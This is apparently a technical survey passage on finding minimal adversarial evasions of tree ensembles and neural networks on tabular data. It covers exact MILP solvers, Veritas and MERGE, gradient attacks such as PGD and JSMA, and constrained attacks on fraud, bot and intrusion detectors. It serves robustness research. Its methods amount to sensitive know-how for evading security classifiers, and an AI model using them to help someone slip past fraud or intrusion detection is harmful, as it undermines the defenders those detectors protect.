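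The program grows in proportion to the ensemble, but the solving time can grow much faster. A model with 1,000 trees of depth 4 has up to 15,000 tests and 16,000 leaves.

### Brittle trees on handwritten digits

Kantchelian and colleagues used the MILP to compare the robustness of seven classifiers that distinguish handwritten twos from sixes. Each image has 784 greyscale pixels, each a number between 0 and 1 that the attacker can change independently. They trained the models on 11,876 images and tuned them directly on the 1,990 test images because they wanted the best version of each. The attacks started from 100 test images that all the models classified correctly.

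The boosted trees and the random forest were among the most accurate models, with test errors of 0.25% and 0.20%, compared with 1.5% for two linear classifiers. But the two tree ensembles were the easiest to evade under all four norms, and changes that were tiny in the L1 or L2 norm were enough. An SVM with an RBF kernel appeared to be the hardest to evade.

The solver found the exact size of the smallest change needed to evade the tree ensembles, the linear models and a model built from 60 linear classifiers. Kantchelian and colleagues used approximate methods for the neural network and the SVM, so the sizes reported for those two are only upper bounds, and both models may be more brittle than they look. This doesn't affect the trees' ranking behind the linear models, because the results for trees and linear models are exact.

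### Training on the attacks

Kantchelian and colleagues also try to repair the boosted trees by training them on attacks. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Before adding each tree, adversarial boosting copies every training image and changes up to 28 pixels in the copy to confuse the current ensemble as much as possible. The next tree trains on the originals and the copies, which keep their correct labels. The researchers chose 28 pixels, the length of the image's diagonal, because changing so few pixels cannot make a two look like a six to a person.

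Solving a MILP for every image in every round would take too long, so they use a greedy search that changes one pixel at a time. To find the best change, their method, symbolic prediction, goes through each tree once and lists the leaves that the image can reach with at most one changed pixel, then adds up the lists from all the trees. For an ensemble of 1,000 trees, their formulas imply a few hundred times less work than re-scoring the image for every possible change.

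After 1,000 rounds, the model had been trained on more than 11 million altered images. It needed trees of depth 6 instead of 4 to stay accurate. It made four mistakes on the 1,990 test images (0.20%), compared with five (0.25%) for the original.

The hardened model was also much harder to analyse. The solver was still running after a day on a six-core machine, so Kantchelian and colleagues started it from the greedy attack and reported the best attack it found within an hour. By this measure, an attacker has to change more pixels to fool the hardened model than to fool any other model. Under the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, however, the hardened model was easier to evade than the original.

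The smallest L1, L2 and L∞ perturbations that fool the original model are known exactly, and smaller ones fool the hardened model, so hardening weakened the model in those norms. The improvement in L0 is less certain because it relies on an upper bound, and the solver may have missed an attack that changes fewer pixels in its one-hour run.

In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik (2014) train a classifier on yes/no features with a MILP that minimises the errors it makes after each attacker has chosen his best evasion. The full program needs a constraint for every input an attacker might switch to, which is far too many. Constraint generation starts with a few of them, solves the program, computes the best evasions of the resulting classifier and adds only the constraints those evasions violate, repeating until none are violated. The result is provably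 optimal for the assumed attacker, whereas adversarial boosting has no such proof.

### How the solving time grows

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) measured how long the MILP takes on ordinary tabular data. The study used SCIP, an open-source solver, on six datasets, including one on malware and one on payment fraud. The random forests had 5 to 125 trees with depths of 3 to 9. For each forest, the study looked for the size of input change at which attacks succeed on about 10% of the inputs the forest classifies correctly.

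The solving time grew exponentially, or as a high power, with both the depth and the number of trees. On the datasets that were hard to verify, a forest with a tenth of the trees gave a similar estimate of the smallest evading change 10 to over 1,000 times faster. Depth affected the estimate more than the number of trees did. On the larger and more complex datasets, deeper trees were vulnerable to smaller changes, so using a shallow forest to estimate the robustness of a deep one would make the deep one look safer than it is.

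Gerlach and colleagues encode categories as consecutive numbers, so a change from the first category to the fifth counts as four times as large as a change from the first to the second. They acknowledge that this limits what the distances mean and suggest other distances for later work. The encoding affects their measurements of solving time less than it affects the distances.

### Best-first search over leaves

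A solver that runs out of time may leave only a weak lower bound. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presents Veritas, a tool designed to produce useful bounds early. Veritas looks for the highest score that any input can reach within a fixed distance of the starting point, rather than the smallest distance at which the label changes. If that score isn't high enough to change the label, no attack exists within that distance.

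As an illustration, take an invented detector with three trees, in which a total above 0 means "human":

| Tree | Test | Value if yes | Value if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fewer than 4 replies | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | fewer than 6 replies | −3 | 1 |
| 3 | fewer than 3 likes | −1 | 0 |

An account with 2 replies and 5 likes scores 2 − 3 + 0 = −1, which means "bot". Adding the best leaf of each tree gives 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, but no account can score 3, because the best leaf of tree 1 requires fewer than four replies and the best leaf of tree 2 requires at least six.

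Veritas runs an A* search in which each state is a list of leaves, one from each of the first few trees. Each step adds a leaf from the next tree, provided that some input reaches all the leaves in the list. The value of a state is g + h, where g is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far. The heuristic h is the sum of the highest leaf value in each remaining tree that is compatible with the list, with each tree considered separately.

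In the example, the search starts with an empty list and the value 3. Choosing the leaf for fewer than four replies gives g = 2, but tree 2 can then contribute only −3, so the value falls to −1. Choosing the leaf for four or more replies gives g = 1 and h = 1 + 0, so the value is 2. From there, the search adds the leaf for six or more replies and then the leaf for three or more likes, which completes the list with a value of 2. No state left to explore has a higher value, so 2 is the highest possible score.

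The proof depends on the heuristic being admissible. Veritas looks for a maximum, so here admissible means that h never underestimates what the remaining trees can add. Any completion of the list uses one leaf from each remaining tree, and each of these leaves must be compatible with the list. Since h takes its maximums over all such leaves, the sum of the chosen leaves cannot exceed h. The heuristic overestimates only if the best leaves of two remaining trees exclude each other, as in the starting state of the example.

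The heuristic is also consistent, because each added leaf narrows the range of inputs and so the maximums for the other trees cannot rise. The search needs no closed list, since the order of the trees is fixed and each state can be reached in only one way.

### Bounds at any moment and a minimal distance

At any point in the search, the highest g + h on the open list is an upper bound on the best score. To get a lower bound as well, Veritas multiplies h by a number ε between 0 and 1. This favours long lists, so the search soon completes one. A complete list corresponds to a real input, whose score is a lower bound on the best score. Veritas then raises ε step by step, reusing the open list instead of starting again.

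Devos and colleagues add that the best score is at most the score found divided by ε. This bound can fail for ensembles with negative leaves. For example, if the search finds an input that scores −1 with ε = 0.5, the formula gives an upper bound of −2, which is below the score already found. The formula can also fail when all the scores found are positive but some leaves are negative. The upper bound from the open list, with the full heuristic, remains valid when leaves are negative.

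A binary search can find the minimal distance by checking whether the highest score within each distance it tries is enough for an attack. Suppose the owner of the invented account can change both counts, and the distance is the larger of the two changes. Within a distance of 4, he can reach six replies, and the highest score is 2, so an attack exists. Within a distance of 2 or 3, tree 2 always outputs −3, so no score exceeds −1 and no attack exists. The counts are whole numbers, so the minimum is 4.

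The binary search needs only the sign of the highest score, which is often clear long before the exact score is known. An upper bound below 0 proves that there is no attack. If time runs out with the upper bound still above 0, Veritas treats an attack as possible and tries a shorter distance. The final answer is still a valid lower bound on the minimal distance, but it may be lower than necessary.

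### Veritas against MERGE

Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with MERGE, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues published in 2019. MERGE starts with the sum of each tree's best leaf, which is 3 in the example, and improves this bound by combining trees. Trees 1 and 2 combine into one tree with values −1 for fewer than four replies, −2 for four or five, and 2 for six or more. The sum of the best leaves is then 2 + 0 = 2, the exact answer. Combining all the trees always gives the exact answer, but the number of leaves can become extremely large. MERGE combines trees in pairs, so 50 trees take only six rounds, but it often stalls after a few.

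The first test used a digit classifier with 50 trees of depth 5 for each of the ten digits. Each of the 1,260 searches looked for the smallest L∞ change to an image that would make the classifier prefer a given wrong digit to the one it had assigned. Each search had ten steps of at most ten seconds. In 99% of the searches, Veritas proved that its answer was the true minimum by finding an attack at one distance and ruling out any attack at the next smaller whole-number distance. It found a larger minimal distance than MERGE in 15.5% of the searches and the same one in the rest. In 59% of the steps, it reached MERGE's best bound more than 1,000 times faster than MERGE did.

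In a second, harder test, Devos and colleagues generated 2,160 random problems for each of four datasets, with 25 to 500 trees of depth 3 to 8. Each problem was to find the highest output of an ensemble when some features were restricted to random ranges. The input did not have to stay close to a starting point. Within 30 seconds, Veritas solved three to five times as many problems exactly as MERGE. The gap between its bounds was at most 50% of the upper bound in more than 95% of cases on three datasets and in 69% on the fourth. MERGE achieved this in 3% to 11% of cases.

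A gap of 50% is far from a proof, so the results also show that exact answers for large ensembles are much easier to find near a given input. Most leaves cannot be reached within a small distance, so the search can ignore them. Devos and colleagues did not time Veritas against the MILP, but relied on earlier work in which MERGE was orders of magnitude faster, although MERGE produces bounds and the MILP finds an exact minimum.

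Veritas can also limit the number of changes, which suits discrete inputs. Devos and colleagues trained 100 trees to predict a YouTube video's views from the presence or absence of 330 words in its title and description. They used Veritas to find a few additional words that would raise the prediction the most. For a video described with the words "epic" and "challenge", adding "album", "video" and "remix" raised the predicted views by almost five orders of magnitude. To find the fewest added words that reach a target prediction, an analyst can allow one word, then two, and so on, until the highest possible prediction reaches the target.

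### Questions about every input at once

The attacks so far start from one particular input. A defender may also want to know whether any input exists for which changing certain features flips the decision. Sensitivity verification looks for two inputs that differ only in those features but get clearly different scores. Researchers usually choose features such as race or gender, to check whether a model is fair. For a bot detector, a natural choice would be the features an attacker can buy.

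The problem is NP-hard, and the search covers the whole input space instead of a small neighbourhood. According to Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, earlier tools solved it with a MILP or with constraints on yes/no variables, but found only a single pair of inputs, which reveals little about how common such pairs are. They therefore count the regions of the input space, as divided by the thresholds, from which such a change is possible. Their tool, XCount, estimates this number to within a chosen error, with a chosen probability. On 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, it was about ten times faster than general counting tools.

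The count gives every region equal weight, whether it contains half of all real accounts or none. To find out how many accounts are affected, an analyst would also have to weight each region by how often real inputs fall into it.

In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) adapted the MILP of Kantchelian and colleagues to find a related fault. A glitch occurs when the output jumps and then jumps back as one feature rises slightly. For example, a model might reject students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65. In most cases, their solver could handle up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 with hundreds of features in about an hour and a half. They found glitches in almost every published model they examined.

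Their paper also shows why an evasion isn't always a flaw in the model. For 258 of 2,200 test inputs, a verification tool found a nearby input that the model labeled differently. For 35 of them, the training data near the input contained both labels, so a boundary had to run through that area. For 137, all the nearby training data had the same label, which suggests the model made a mistake. The other 86 had too little training data nearby to tell.

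### Intrusion detectors that held up

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, found that tree ensembles are hard to evade when they detect attacks in network traffic, although the digit benchmark suggests they are easy to evade. The data come from a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a standard collection of recorded traffic. Each input is a flow, or one connection between two computers, described by 82 numbers such as its duration and packet sizes. Zaro trained a random forest with 100 trees, a boosted ensemble with 300 trees of depth 8, and two neural networks. Each detector's threshold flags about 1% of harmless flows.

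The attacker in this study can change 42 of the 82 features, mostly the size, number and timing of the packets he sends. He can't change the victim's replies or the connection's technical flags. Every change must stay within a box that lets a typical feature grow by a factor of about 1.9 at the smaller budget and 5 at the larger one.

Several approximate attacks barely affected the tree ensembles. To check whether these attacks were simply too weak, Zaro solved a MILP based on the one by Kantchelian and colleagues for up to 200 flows of each attack type, in five repetitions with different training samples. The solver only had to decide whether the box contained any evasion. Where it reached no decision, the share of detected flows lies between two bounds:

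| Detector | Budget 0.2 (factor of about 1.9) | Budget 0.5 (factor of about 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8% to 99.9% | 98.8% to 99.3% |
| Boosted trees | 100.0% | 99.3% to 99.7% |

Across all the runs, the solver found 55 evasions that worked on the real model and left 49 cases undecided. In some of the undecided cases the solver ran out of time, and in others its answer did not fool the real model. An analyst should therefore always test a solver's attack on the model.

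The neural networks did much worse at the larger budget. Approximate attacks reduced detection to 18.7% for one network and 66.7% for the other. A stronger attack could only lower these figures, while the figures for the trees are proven. The trees were therefore more robust than the neural networks under these rules, the reverse of what the digit benchmark suggested.

One possible explanation is that the attacker could change all 784 pixels of the digits, while 40 of the 82 traffic features were off limits. Zaro suspects that the trees rely heavily on those 40 features but did not test this. Solving the same program with all the features unlocked would show whether the restriction explains the result.

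The data also differ in that flows from one attack often have nearly identical statistics, and flows from the same session appear in both the training and the test data. The 1% threshold probably also makes evasion harder. A detector that separates the two classes almost perfectly can have a low threshold, so an attacker has to make the traffic look very harmless. The digit models instead used the ordinary boundary at 0.

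Kantchelian and colleagues computed how far each image is from its nearest adversarial example, whereas Zaro checked only whether one exists within a fixed box and found none for most flows. Those flows may still have an adversarial example just outside the box, so for them the study gives only a lower bound on the minimal cost.

The box also contains many combinations of numbers that no real connection could produce, such as a rate that doesn't match the number of bytes and the duration. The proofs still hold, because a box without evasions contains no realistic ones either, but some of the 55 evasions may be impossible in practice.

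A proof for known attacks does not cover new ones. When Zaro removed one type of attack from the training data, the random forest detected an average of 76.2% of that type's flows, and the boosted trees detected only 40.2%.

### Exact solvers for neural networks

MILP solvers can also find minimal attacks on neural networks with ReLUs. Each ReLU gets a yes/no variable η that says whether it is active. If its input z always lies between two known numbers M⁻ and M⁺, with M⁻ negative and M⁺ positive, its output y must satisfy

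y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z − M⁻(1 − η) and y ≤ M⁺η.

These constraints force y = z when η = 1 and y = 0 when η = 0. If M⁻ and M⁺ are far from the values z takes, the relaxed program allows many impossible outputs, so its lower bounds are weak. The tree encoding avoids such constants. According to Vidal and Ferry, MILP solvers can handle networks with up to a few thousand ReLUs.

The best current tools instead start by calculating a range for every ReLU's input from the allowed range of the network's inputs, a technique called bound propagation. If a ReLU is always active or always inactive over its range, the tool doesn't need to consider two cases for it. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, z = 2x − 3 is always negative, so a ReLU with input z always outputs 0. If the bounds don't settle the question, the tool picks an undecided ReLU and treats its two cases separately, as in branch and bound.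 Much of this computation runs on graphics processors. According to Vidal and Ferry, all the top tools in recent editions of the annual verification competition VNN-COMP work this way.

Other tools use satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine logical reasoning about yes/no choices with arithmetic. An early example was Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues used on networks of 300 ReLUs, and its successor is Marabou. NeuralSAT, which came second in the 2025 competition, is structured like an SMT solver and adds bounds from linear programs.

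Vidal and Ferry report that one recent bound-propagation method scales to tens of thousands of neurons. According to the survey, networks in everyday use are often far larger, except where engineers deliberately keep them small, as in aircraft control. Detectors for tabular data can also be small. The larger of the two networks in the bot study by Kulynych and colleagues had 2,500 hidden units, about the most a MILP solver can handle.

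## Gradient attacks on relaxed inputs

Many neural networks are too large for an exact solver, but an attacker can use the slope, or gradient, of the network's score, which a tree ensemble doesn't have. The gradient shows which small changes to the input lower the score fastest, and a computer can calculate it for all features at once. Counts and categories can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, so a gradient attack relaxes the inputs to real-valued vectors, searches among those vectors, and converts the result back into a valid input.

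### Stepping, projecting and rounding

He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, describe the standard methods. The fast gradient sign method calculates the gradient of the classifier's error and moves every feature by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α:

x_{i+1} = Proj[x_i + α · sign(gradient of the error at x_i)].

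Proj replaces a point outside the attacker's budget with the nearest point inside it. On a table with categories, the whole attack runs as follows:

1. Write each category as a one-hot vector and scale the numbers to similar ranges.
2. Take a gradient step.
3. Project the result back into the budget and the allowed range of each feature.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Round the counts to whole numbers. In each one-hot block, set the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0.
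6. Run the classifier on the rounded input to see whether it still gives the wrong label.

Rounding in step 5 can undo the attack. Suppose a detector reads ten categorical features, switching any one of them to another category lowers the score by 1, and the score must fall by 4. An attack that changes all ten equally moves each one 40% of the way, for example from (0, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0.6, 0.4, 0), which lowers the score by exactly 4. But the original category still has the largest entry in every block, so rounding returns the account unchanged, although four complete switches would have worked. Rounding after every small step also fails, because the search would never leave its starting point.

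PGD usually starts from a random point near the original input because the gradient at the input itself can be zero. For example, a detector might flag an account with either of two warning signs, a and b, using the score 0.5 − max(0, 1 − a − b). An account with both signs scores 0.5, and a slight change to a or b does not change the score, so the gradient is zero and an attack that starts there never moves. From the random point a = 0.3, b = 0.4, the gradient leads to (0, 0), the only one of the four discrete inputs that the detector accepts.

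The projection also needs a budget that makes sense for fractions. Kireev and colleagues take the price K of the cheapest switch available for a category and charge K times half the L1 distance. A complete switch has an L1 distance of 2 and costs K, and moving 40% of the way costs 0.4K. The relaxed cost never exceeds the real one, so the relaxed region contains every real input the attacker can afford. It also contains impossible ones, such as (0, 1, 1, 0), a payment sent from two devices at once, for half the price of a switch. For numeric features, they allow different prices for increases and decreases. They can also handle a price of the form K|e^x − e^x′| by transforming the feature so that the price becomes linear. (They print the transformation as ln x, but it should be e^x.)

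### Which of these costs prove something

The three-flag detector from the section on graph search computes the score 4A + 3B + 2C − 4 and outputs "bot" when the score is above 0. The attacker's account has all three flags on and scores 5. Switching off A costs 3, and switching off B or C costs 2 each. The table compares relaxed attacks with the real accounts that rounding produces. It includes the cheapest relaxed attack and two versions of the gradient sign attack, which lowers all three flags equally.

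| Attack | Share of A, B, C removed | Cost | Label | Real account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed minimum | 0.5, 1, 0 | 3.5 | human | no |
| Sign attack, steps of 0.01 | 0.56 each | 3.92 | human | no |
| Sign attack, steps of 0.2 | 0.6 each | 4.2 | human | no |
| Relaxed minimum, rounded down | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | bot | yes |
| Relaxed minimum, rounded up | 1, 1, 0 | 5 | human | yes |
| Sign attack, rounded to nearest | 1, 1, 1 | 7 | human | yes |
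| True minimum | 0, 1, 1 | 4 | human | yes |

The relaxed minimum of 3.5 is a lower bound on the true minimum because every real attack is also available in the relaxed problem. Establishing this bound requires a proof that no relaxed attack costs less than 3.5, which is short in this case. Removing B lowers the score by 1.5 points per unit of cost, removing A by 1.33 and removing C by 1, so the cheapest way to close a gap of 5 is to remove all of B and then as much of A as necessary. The rounded attacks, which cost 5 and 7, give upper bounds because they produce real accounts that the detector accepts.

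The unrounded sign attacks don't bound the true minimum cost from above or below. The attack at cost 3.92 sets a flag to 0.44, which no real account can have, so 3.92 is not an upper bound. A real attack costs 4, so the result of 4.2 is not a lower bound either. The step size alone determines whether the result is above or below 4.

For a linear score over independent yes/no features, the minimum-cost relaxed attack makes at most one partial change, here to A. Completing that change gives a real attack, so the true minimum cost exceeds the relaxed one by less than the cost of a single change. This gap matters little if an evasion takes fifty changes of similar cost, but a great deal if it takes one or two. The bot accounts studied by Kulynych and colleagues needed 2.2 changes on average, which helps explain how a discrete minimum could be 26 times the relaxed distance.

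With a neural network, gradient descent finds an attack on the relaxed inputs but does not prove that it is the cheapest. A certified lower bound on the attack's cost requires a verifier or an exact solver, even for the relaxed problem.

### Using the gradient to choose whole changes

An attacker can avoid rounding by using the gradient only to rank complete changes. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues introduced for images in 2016, works this way. It calculates how strongly each feature affects the model's outputs, changes the features that help most, and repeats. *DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original version changes two features at a time. Later versions change one.

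The method suits yes/no features because each step flips a feature completely. In the same year, Grosse and colleagues adapted it to attack a neural network that detected Android malware from lists of yes/no features. Researchers have also used gradients to rank word swaps in text.

JSMA is a form of hill climbing, and on the three-flag detector it misses the cheapest attack just as greedy search does. On a neural network its ranking of features may also be wrong, because the slope at the current input measures the effect of a tiny change and a flip is a large one. In the detector with two warning signs, both slopes are zero, so they give no basis for choosing either sign.

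### Rules that connect features

Rounding each feature separately can still leave an impossible input. The authors of *CaFA* give the example of a website described as having 100% empty links and 20% external links, which cannot both be true. Their system deals with such combinations in three stages:

1. Before the attack, it searches the training data for denial constraints. Each one lists statements that cannot all be true together. The system accepts constraints that a few rows break, so that a faulty row doesn't eliminate a good rule.
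2. A version of PGD called TabPGD looks for a misclassified input. It respects the type and range of each feature and tries to limit both the size and the number of changes.
3. A solver for logical conditions moves the result to an input that satisfies the constraints, while trying to keep the wrong label.

The attacker must know the model, which must be a neural network. If the mined rules are too loose, the attack may return an impossible input, whose cost is not an upper bound on a real attacker's minimum cost. If the rules are too strict, the attack may miss cheaper inputs that are possible.

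An earlier study found that attacks rarely succeed when they must satisfy constraints mined from the data, and concluded that such constraints make a model more robust. Its attacks succeeded on at most 60.0% of inputs, but TabPGD succeeded on 87.6% with constraints from the same mining method. The earlier attacks therefore failed mostly because of their own limitations, which is the usual danger of inferring robustness from an approximate method.

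Another approach is to add a penalty for violating constraints to the quantity that the gradient attack maximises. If total debt must equal mortgage debt plus card debt, the penalty grows with the difference between the two sides. Simonetto and colleagues used this penalty in their C-PGD attack. Their later version, CAPGD, adapts its step size and repairs the input during the search. The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) combines CAPGD with an evolutionary search, which it uses on inputs where gradient steps fail. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes CAA as enforcing both feature types and semantic constraints. A penalty alone only discourages violations, so the attacker still has to check the final input.

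### Success rates without a minimum

Most studies of attacks on tabular data report how often an attack succeeds. A benchmark by He and colleagues tests five attacks on four models and eleven datasets, some purely numerical and others with categorical features too. It includes bounded attacks, which maximise the error within a budget, and unbounded attacks, which look for the smallest change that flips the label. Besides the success rate, it measures how close the changed input is to the original, how many features changed, how unusual the result is for the dataset, and whether the attack altered features that normally vary little. These measures can be used to compare attacks with each other, but they don't show how far an attack is from the cheapest one.

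A gradient attack's success rate is a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, provided all the counted inputs are valid, because a better white-box attack may succeed where the gradient attack fails. He and colleagues chose white-box attacks partly because they regard them as an upper bound on vulnerability, but this holds only in the sense that an attacker who knows the model is the worst case.

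Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, measured how much invalid inputs can distort the rate. They attacked a network intrusion detector built with CatBoost, a tree-ensemble library. The detector used two numbers and two categories (the connection's protocol and state) and classified 99.74% of the test data correctly. Because the trees have no gradient, the researchers left out the one attack in their toolkit that needs one and used the others, which only query the model. They ran each image-style attack on 1,000 connections, first in its original form and then with a repair step that rounds the numbers and keeps one category per block.

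| Attack | Predictions changed, no repair | Predictions changed, with repair |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% |

Without repair, HopSkipJump set entries that should be 0 or 1 to values as high as 247,739, and typically made several connection states active at once. Even the repaired inputs may be impossible, because the repair checks each feature separately and could pair a protocol with a state that protocol cannot have.

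A third method, A2PM, which makes valid changes from the start, changed 89.2% of the predictions, compared with 81.8% for HopSkipJump without any restrictions. A perfect unrestricted search would do at least as well as a restricted one, because it can also choose valid inputs. HopSkipJump's 81.8% is therefore not an upper bound on the detector's vulnerability, even though it counts impossible inputs. A2PM was also faster, taking 0.17 seconds for all 1,000 connections, while HopSkipJump took more than three minutes.

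Silva and colleagues combine their measurements into a robustness score from 0 to 100 that gives little weight to unrealistic inputs. Based on the strongest attacks, the detector scored 73 with the unrepaired image-style methods and 13 with the repaired ones plus A2PM. Their formula would give about 55 for the repaired methods alone, so A2PM accounts for most of the drop. Testing with only the image-style methods would have made the detector look robust.

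Kazoom and colleagues propose an attack that uses only the model's labels, so it works on trees as well as networks. It ranks features by their influence on the prediction, makes larger and larger random changes until the label flips, and then bisects between the last correctly labelled input and the first misclassified one. Finally, it moves features back towards their original values one at a time, as long as the label stays wrong. On eight models and five datasets, it produced the label the attacker wanted in 95% to 100% of cases.

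Some of these successes are weak evidence about the models' robustness. In one dataset, the task is to predict which way a balance scale tips from the weights on it. If the attack moves enough weight to tip the scale the other way, the new label is correct. On another dataset, one of the models was right only 22% of the time before the attack.

Kazoom and colleagues call the final input minimal, but only in the sense that undoing any single change would make the attack fail. Suppose the score must fall by 10 and the attack has made ten changes worth 1 point each. It cannot undo any of them, even if a single change to another feature would have been enough. Lowd and Meek's query algorithm also tries to replace two changes with a new one, and its factor-of-two guarantee depends on that step. Kazoom and colleagues do not compare their attacks with a proven minimum.

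### Graph search against gradient descent

Kireev and colleagues compared their greedy graph search with a gradient attack as well as with exact minimums. At each step, the graph search makes the change that most raises the classifier's confidence in the wanted label per dollar, and it keeps only the resulting input. The gradient attack runs PGD with the relaxed costs described above for 100 or 1,000 steps, then rounds the result. They used both to attack TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, which was trained to detect payment fraud.

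The graph search succeeded more often than PGD at every budget and found cheaper attacks. Its attacks on TabNet cost 1.03 times the exact minimum on average, compared with 1.8 times across all three types of classifier.

Graph search had an advantage on the fraud data. The attacker could change only three features, all categorical: the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the payment card type for $20. Graph search switches whole categories, so it had few options to try, while PGD had to search through fractional mixtures of them. These prices probably also explain why a few greedy attacks cost more than 100 times the minimum. For example, changing the card type when a new email domain would have been enough costs 100 times as much as necessary.

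The PGD baseline may also have been weaker than intended. The relaxed cost includes a factor of ½ for categories, but the printed projection algorithm omits it. If the code did too, fully switching a category counted as twice its cost, which would have made PGD's budget too small for exactly the features the attacker could change.

Kireev and colleagues also tested variants of the graph search on the fraud and Twitter bot data. Keeping the best 10 or 100 inputs at each step instead of one gave the same success rate to the nearest percentage point. The ranking rule mattered more. With an unlimited budget on the fraud data, ranking by gain in confidence per dollar succeeded on 68% of inputs, while ranking by an A*-style sum of the cost and the classifier's confidence succeeded on 53%. The A*-style search had none of the guarantees of A* because it kept only one input at each step.

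### Measuring the gap to a certified minimum

Few other studies measure how far an approximate attack is from a proven minimum. Lowd and Meek's spam test and the bot experiment by Kulynych and colleagues did so for linear classifiers. Pal and colleagues ran a much larger test on neural networks. They studied counterfactual explanations, which pose the same problem as finding the cheapest evasion.

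Their networks have 2 to 32 layers of 64 units and classify four datasets on income, credit and reoffending. Each problem limits the ranges of features, the direction in which some can change, and the permitted categories. On some datasets, certain features cannot change at all. The researchers tested 50 starting inputs for each trained network under three norms, for a total of 9,000 cases. On networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers, they also ran two MILP formulations for up to 60 seconds per input. At least one formulation proved the minimum in 3,448 of these 5,400 cases.

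The new approximate method, DASH, combines gradients with discrete search. In each of up to ten rounds it does the following:

1. It changes one feature at a time, trying every permitted category and several step sizes for numbers. The shortest step is close to the smallest one that could flip the label, which DASH calculates from a Lipschitz bound for that feature.
2. It calculates gradients at the most promising inputs and changes several features at once, both from those inputs and from the original one.
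3. It keeps up to 16 inputs for the next round, ranked by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left.

The attack checks the constraints on every input it tries, so it doesn't need to repair invalid ones at the end. After finding an adversarial example, it uses bisection to shrink the numeric changes while keeping the categories fixed.

The estimate in step 3 is similar to the heuristic in A*, but it assumes the score will keep falling at the average rate so far. The estimate may be too high, so the method doesn't prove that its result is minimal. DASH came within 1% of the certified minimum in 82.7% of the 3,448 cases. The next table shows the results for the 1,071 cases measured in the L1 norm. Its last two columns cover only the cases in which a method returned a valid input.

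| Method | Valid inputs returned | Within 5% of the minimum | Median cost / minimum | Worst cost / minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | 1,071 | 99.0% | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Gradient descent with a penalty | 1,055 | 76.8% | 1.00 | 87 |
| PGD with bisection over the budget | 1,059 | 30.7% | 1.51 | 2,001 |
| Greedy search based on JSMA | 1,057 | 6.3% | 1.71 | 1,043 |
| FAB, an image attack | 426 | 39.6% | 1.00 | 1.11 |

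FAB came very close to the minimum when its result was valid, but it accounted for no constraints other than the range of each feature. Over all 9,000 cases, FAB and a similar image attack, DeepFool, flipped the label at least 90% of the time on each dataset, but on three of the four datasets only 1.5% to 29.6% of their results were valid.

PGD came within 5% of the minimum in every certified case on the income data, but in only 2.6% of certified cases on the reoffending data. The minimum attack in the L1 norm usually changes one feature, and PGD often changes more than necessary. With eight-layer networks on one of the credit datasets, its typical attack changed four features, two of them unnecessarily. Repairing the categories in PGD's final output raised the share of all cases within 5% of the best known attack only from 40.7% to 41.1%.

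The largest ratios exaggerate the failures, as the ratio of 26 did in the bot experiment. The greedy search moves numeric features in steps of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so if the minimum is 0.0001, its first step is already 1,000 times the minimum. The median and the share within 5% are more informative.

Pal and colleagues wrote their own versions of all the competing methods, which might do better with other settings. The certified cases are also easier than the rest. In the L1 norm, the better MILP formulation proved the minimum for 94.5% of inputs on networks with two layers, but for only 31.5% on networks with eight. On the income data with eight layers, it solved 2% of inputs, with a median minimum distance of 0.017, while DASH's attacks on all the inputs had a median distance of 0.694. The test therefore shows that DASH is nearly exact when an attack is close by, but not how well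 it performs on inputs whose nearest attacks are farther away, which a defender would consider safe.

Even the certified minimum is partly relaxed. The constraints keep categories valid but do not require whole numbers, so a solution may add a third of a prior offence to someone's record. When a solution changes a feature that should be a whole number, the certified value is only a lower bound on the cost for a real person.

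One of the exact solvers also proved that no permitted change flips the label for four combinations of input and network. The approximate methods found no valid attack for these, but they also found none for other inputs where an attack exists, so only the exact solver could distinguish the two cases.

### Large networks, trees and strict rules

Gradient attacks do best on large networks with many numeric features. Pal and colleagues also tested classifiers on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, where almost any small change is allowed. FAB came within 5% of the best known attack for 97% to 99% of the images, compared with 45% to 61% for DASH. On a network that classifies cells from the activity of 50 genes, PGD came within 5% for every input in the L2 and L∞ norms. No exact solver ran on these networks, so the best known attack is the best one that any method found.

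Gradient attacks are also faster. Kireev and colleagues report that their graph search can take seconds and thousands of queries to find one adversarial example. That is acceptable for testing a detector but too slow for adversarial training, which needs new examples in every round. They therefore train with PGD on the relaxed region, even though their graph search is the better attack. The region contains every real attack within the budget, so a proof that no point in it fools the network would also cover real inputs, but PGD failing to find such a point does not prove that none exists.

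Gradient attacks don't work on tree ensembles, and neither does estimating the gradient from queries. In the test by Silva and colleagues, zeroth order optimization, which estimates gradients from small changes to the input, never fooled the CatBoost detector. An attacker can train a neural network to imitate the trees and attack that instead, but inputs that fool the network may not fool the trees. Label-only attacks, graph search and the exact tree solvers work on the trees directly.

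Strict rules between features make gradient attacks difficult, even on neural networks. If two debt features must add up to a third feature, almost every gradient step breaks the rule, and correcting the input may push it back across the decision boundary. Constraints that fix or limit each feature separately are much easier to handle because the projection can enforce them at every step.

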